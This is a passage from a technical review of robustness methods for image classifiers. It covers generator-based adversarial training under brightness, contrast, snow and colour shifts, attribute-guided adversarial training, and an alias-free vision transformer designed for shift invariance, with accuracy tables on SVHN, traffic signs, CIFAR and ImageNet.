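This has the same form as ordinary adversarial training, but it searches over the generator's settings instead of a pixel ball. In practice, Robey also included the loss on the original image and tried several ways of choosing *δ*. The table gives percent accuracy under the new condition for house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs.

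| Training | House numbers, low to high contrast | House numbers, bright to dark | Signs, low to high contrast | Signs, dark to bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.2 | 33.3 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| Adversarial, pixel ball | 32.9 | 30.6 | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Generator, one random *δ* | 60.2 | 68.2 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Generator, worst of ten *δ* | 58.1 | 66.5 | 73.9 | 79.1 |
| Generator, five random *δ* | 62.1 | 63.2 | 78.4 | 82.0 |
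| Generator, gradient search for *δ* | 40.7 | 19.3 | 78.8 | 74.8 |

Adversarial training in a pixel ball always scored within a few points of ordinary training. This comparison is limited because Robey used a bound of 0.3, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for small colour images.

The generator improved accuracy by up to 35 points, but it had the advantage of learning from unlabelled images of the new condition, which ordinary and adversarial training did not use. The comparison also leaves out training on images with simple changes in brightness and contrast, which might have worked as well for these conditions.

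Other tests used changes that are harder to reproduce with a simple formula. In a test on street signs in snow, the generator and all the classifiers trained only on images with no snow or the lightest of five levels. At the heaviest level, the classifiers trained with the generator were about 15 percentage points more accurate than the others. In another test, the digits 0 to 4 always had a blue background in training and the digits 5 to 9 a red one. When all the test digits were on red, accuracy was 50.7% with ordinary training and 50.6% with adversarial training. Training with a generator that could produce both colours raised accuracy to 96.2%, because colour no longer predicted the digit.

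A generator can sometimes be reused on another dataset. One that had learned brightness changes from German traffic signs raised accuracy on darkened signs in a second dataset from 47.6% to 73.0%. On overexposed signs in that dataset, however, accuracy was 65.9% after training with one random *δ* and 66.0% after ordinary training.

### When the generator is wrong

A bad generator may neither help nor hurt the classifier. Robey saved the contrast generator at several points in its training and used each copy to train a classifier. After 10 steps, the generator produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it did about as well as one trained the ordinary way. Classifiers became more stable as the generator improved. The clean images in the training loss probably limited the damage from the early copies.

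It is worse if the generator changes the class, because training then attaches the old label to the new image. This happened in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2021), where a classifier had to name the colour of a single block while a generator changed the block's size, shape and material. The method searches for images that differ as much as possible from the original but still receive the same label. It raised accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of material and position from 59.90% to 69.49%. But when the researchers gave too much weight to making the images different, the generator drew several blocks of different colours in one picture.

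Such a picture has no single correct colour, and training on it with the original label teaches the network to ignore a change that matters. This is the same error as using a pixel ball that contains images from another class.

Searching for difficult images can make the problem worse because it tends to select the generator's mistakes. This may be one reason why Robey found that training on the worst of ten settings was often no better than training on a single random one, whereas choosing the worst version clearly helped with exact shifts and rotations. Robey suggests a different explanation, that variety may matter more than difficulty.

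Gokhale and colleagues write that their method also protects against imperceptible pixel perturbations, but the tests they report use random noise instead of an attack. On CIFAR-10 images with severe noise, their method raised accuracy from 45.5% to 65.8%, while a form of adversarial training reached 75.4%. For this test, they had trained on images with noise and blur, so the gain doesn't show that training on shape or lighting would protect against small perturbations.

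### Built-in stability: the alias-free transformer

*Alias-Free ViT* describes a transformer designed so that its output hardly changes when the image shifts, even by a fraction of a pixel. The main obstacle is aliasing, in which detail too fine for a grid appears as a false, broader pattern. If a layer keeps every second value of the row 1, 0, 1, 0, it gets 1, 1, which looks like a uniformly bright area. If the row shifts by one pixel, the layer gets 0, 0, which looks uniformly dark, so the next layer receives a completely different input.

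To avoid aliasing when downsampling, the network removes detail that the coarser grid cannot represent before it drops any positions. Activation functions also cause aliasing, because they are nonlinear and create new fine detail. For example, squaring a wave produces a wave with half the wavelength. The network therefore raises the resolution before each activation, then removes the excess detail and returns to the original resolution.

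Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different parts of the image, needs another change. The transformer describes each patch of the image by a list of features, which form one row of a table. From this table it computes three others, the queries *Q*, keys *K* and values *V*. Apart from a scaling factor, ordinary attention is

softmax(*QK*ᵀ) · *V*

where softmax turns each row of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The product *QK*ᵀ compares every patch with every other. When the picture moves by less than a patch, the contents of all the patches change, and the softmax turns these changes into something other than a simple shift of the output.

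The paper proves that attention of the following form avoids this problem:

*Q* · *h*(*K*ᵀ*V*)

Here *h* can be any function. Each entry of *K*ᵀ*V* compares two features, not two patches, by multiplying their values at each position and adding the products. If a key feature has the values 1, 2, 0, 0 across four positions and a value feature has 3, 1, 0, 0, the sum is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Shifting both by one position gives 0, 1, 2, 0 and 0, 3, 1, 0, and the sum is still 5. Since *K*ᵀ*V* stays the same and *Q* moves with the picture, the output also moves with the picture. This also holds for shifts by a fraction of a position if the picture wraps around and there is no aliasing. The network uses a version called cross-covariance attention, from an earlier transformer, XCiT.

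The design also drops the positional encodings that normally mark where each patch is, and it normalises the size of the features over the whole image instead of patch by patch. The table compares the small version of the network with XCiT and with a version that uses Chaman and Dokmanić's adaptive sampling. All figures are percentages on ImageNet with wrap-around shifts. The worst-case test covers shifts of up to 3 pixels in half-pixel steps.

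| Network | Clean accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts | Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 71.3 |
| Adaptive sampling | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 78.2 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.1 |

The alias-free network loses less than a point of accuracy under the worst shift, while XCiT loses more than ten. The half-pixel test is also fairly easy for adaptive sampling. The method's output is the same for any two shifts that differ by whole pixels, so only four cases in the grid can give different results.

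The paper also tests two more realistic kinds of movement, a sliding window and small bilinear shifts. The alias-free network was again the most accurate under the worst shift, ahead of XCiT, adaptive sampling and three other transformers, although its design does not guarantee stability in these tests.

Training the small alias-free network took 487 hours, compared with 69 for XCiT, mostly because of the repeated changes in resolution. The design can also reduce accuracy on small datasets. When trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the alias-free network scored 83.4% and XCiT 85.3%. With ImageNet pretraining, they scored 85.8% and 85.6%, respectively.

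The paper uses "adversarial" to mean the worst-case translation and does not test pixel perturbations. Robustness to those could even be lower, because Singla and colleagues showed that shift invariance can shrink the margin.

The alias-free design covers only translation, and designs that cover other transformations also leave some out. Yang and colleagues tested a network designed for translations, reflections and quarter turns. Its grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the rotations went up to 30 degrees, was only 16.85%. Training it on random rotations raised this to 71.64%, slightly below the 73.22% of an ordinary network trained with random transformations and the KL penalty.

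They also tried estimating each image's shift and rotation with a separate network and undoing them before classification. This gave 44.88% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, because transforming an image twice removes more of its content. Accuracy rose to 83.05% when they subtracted the estimated transformation from the real one and applied only the difference to the original image, but a deployed classifier would not have the original.
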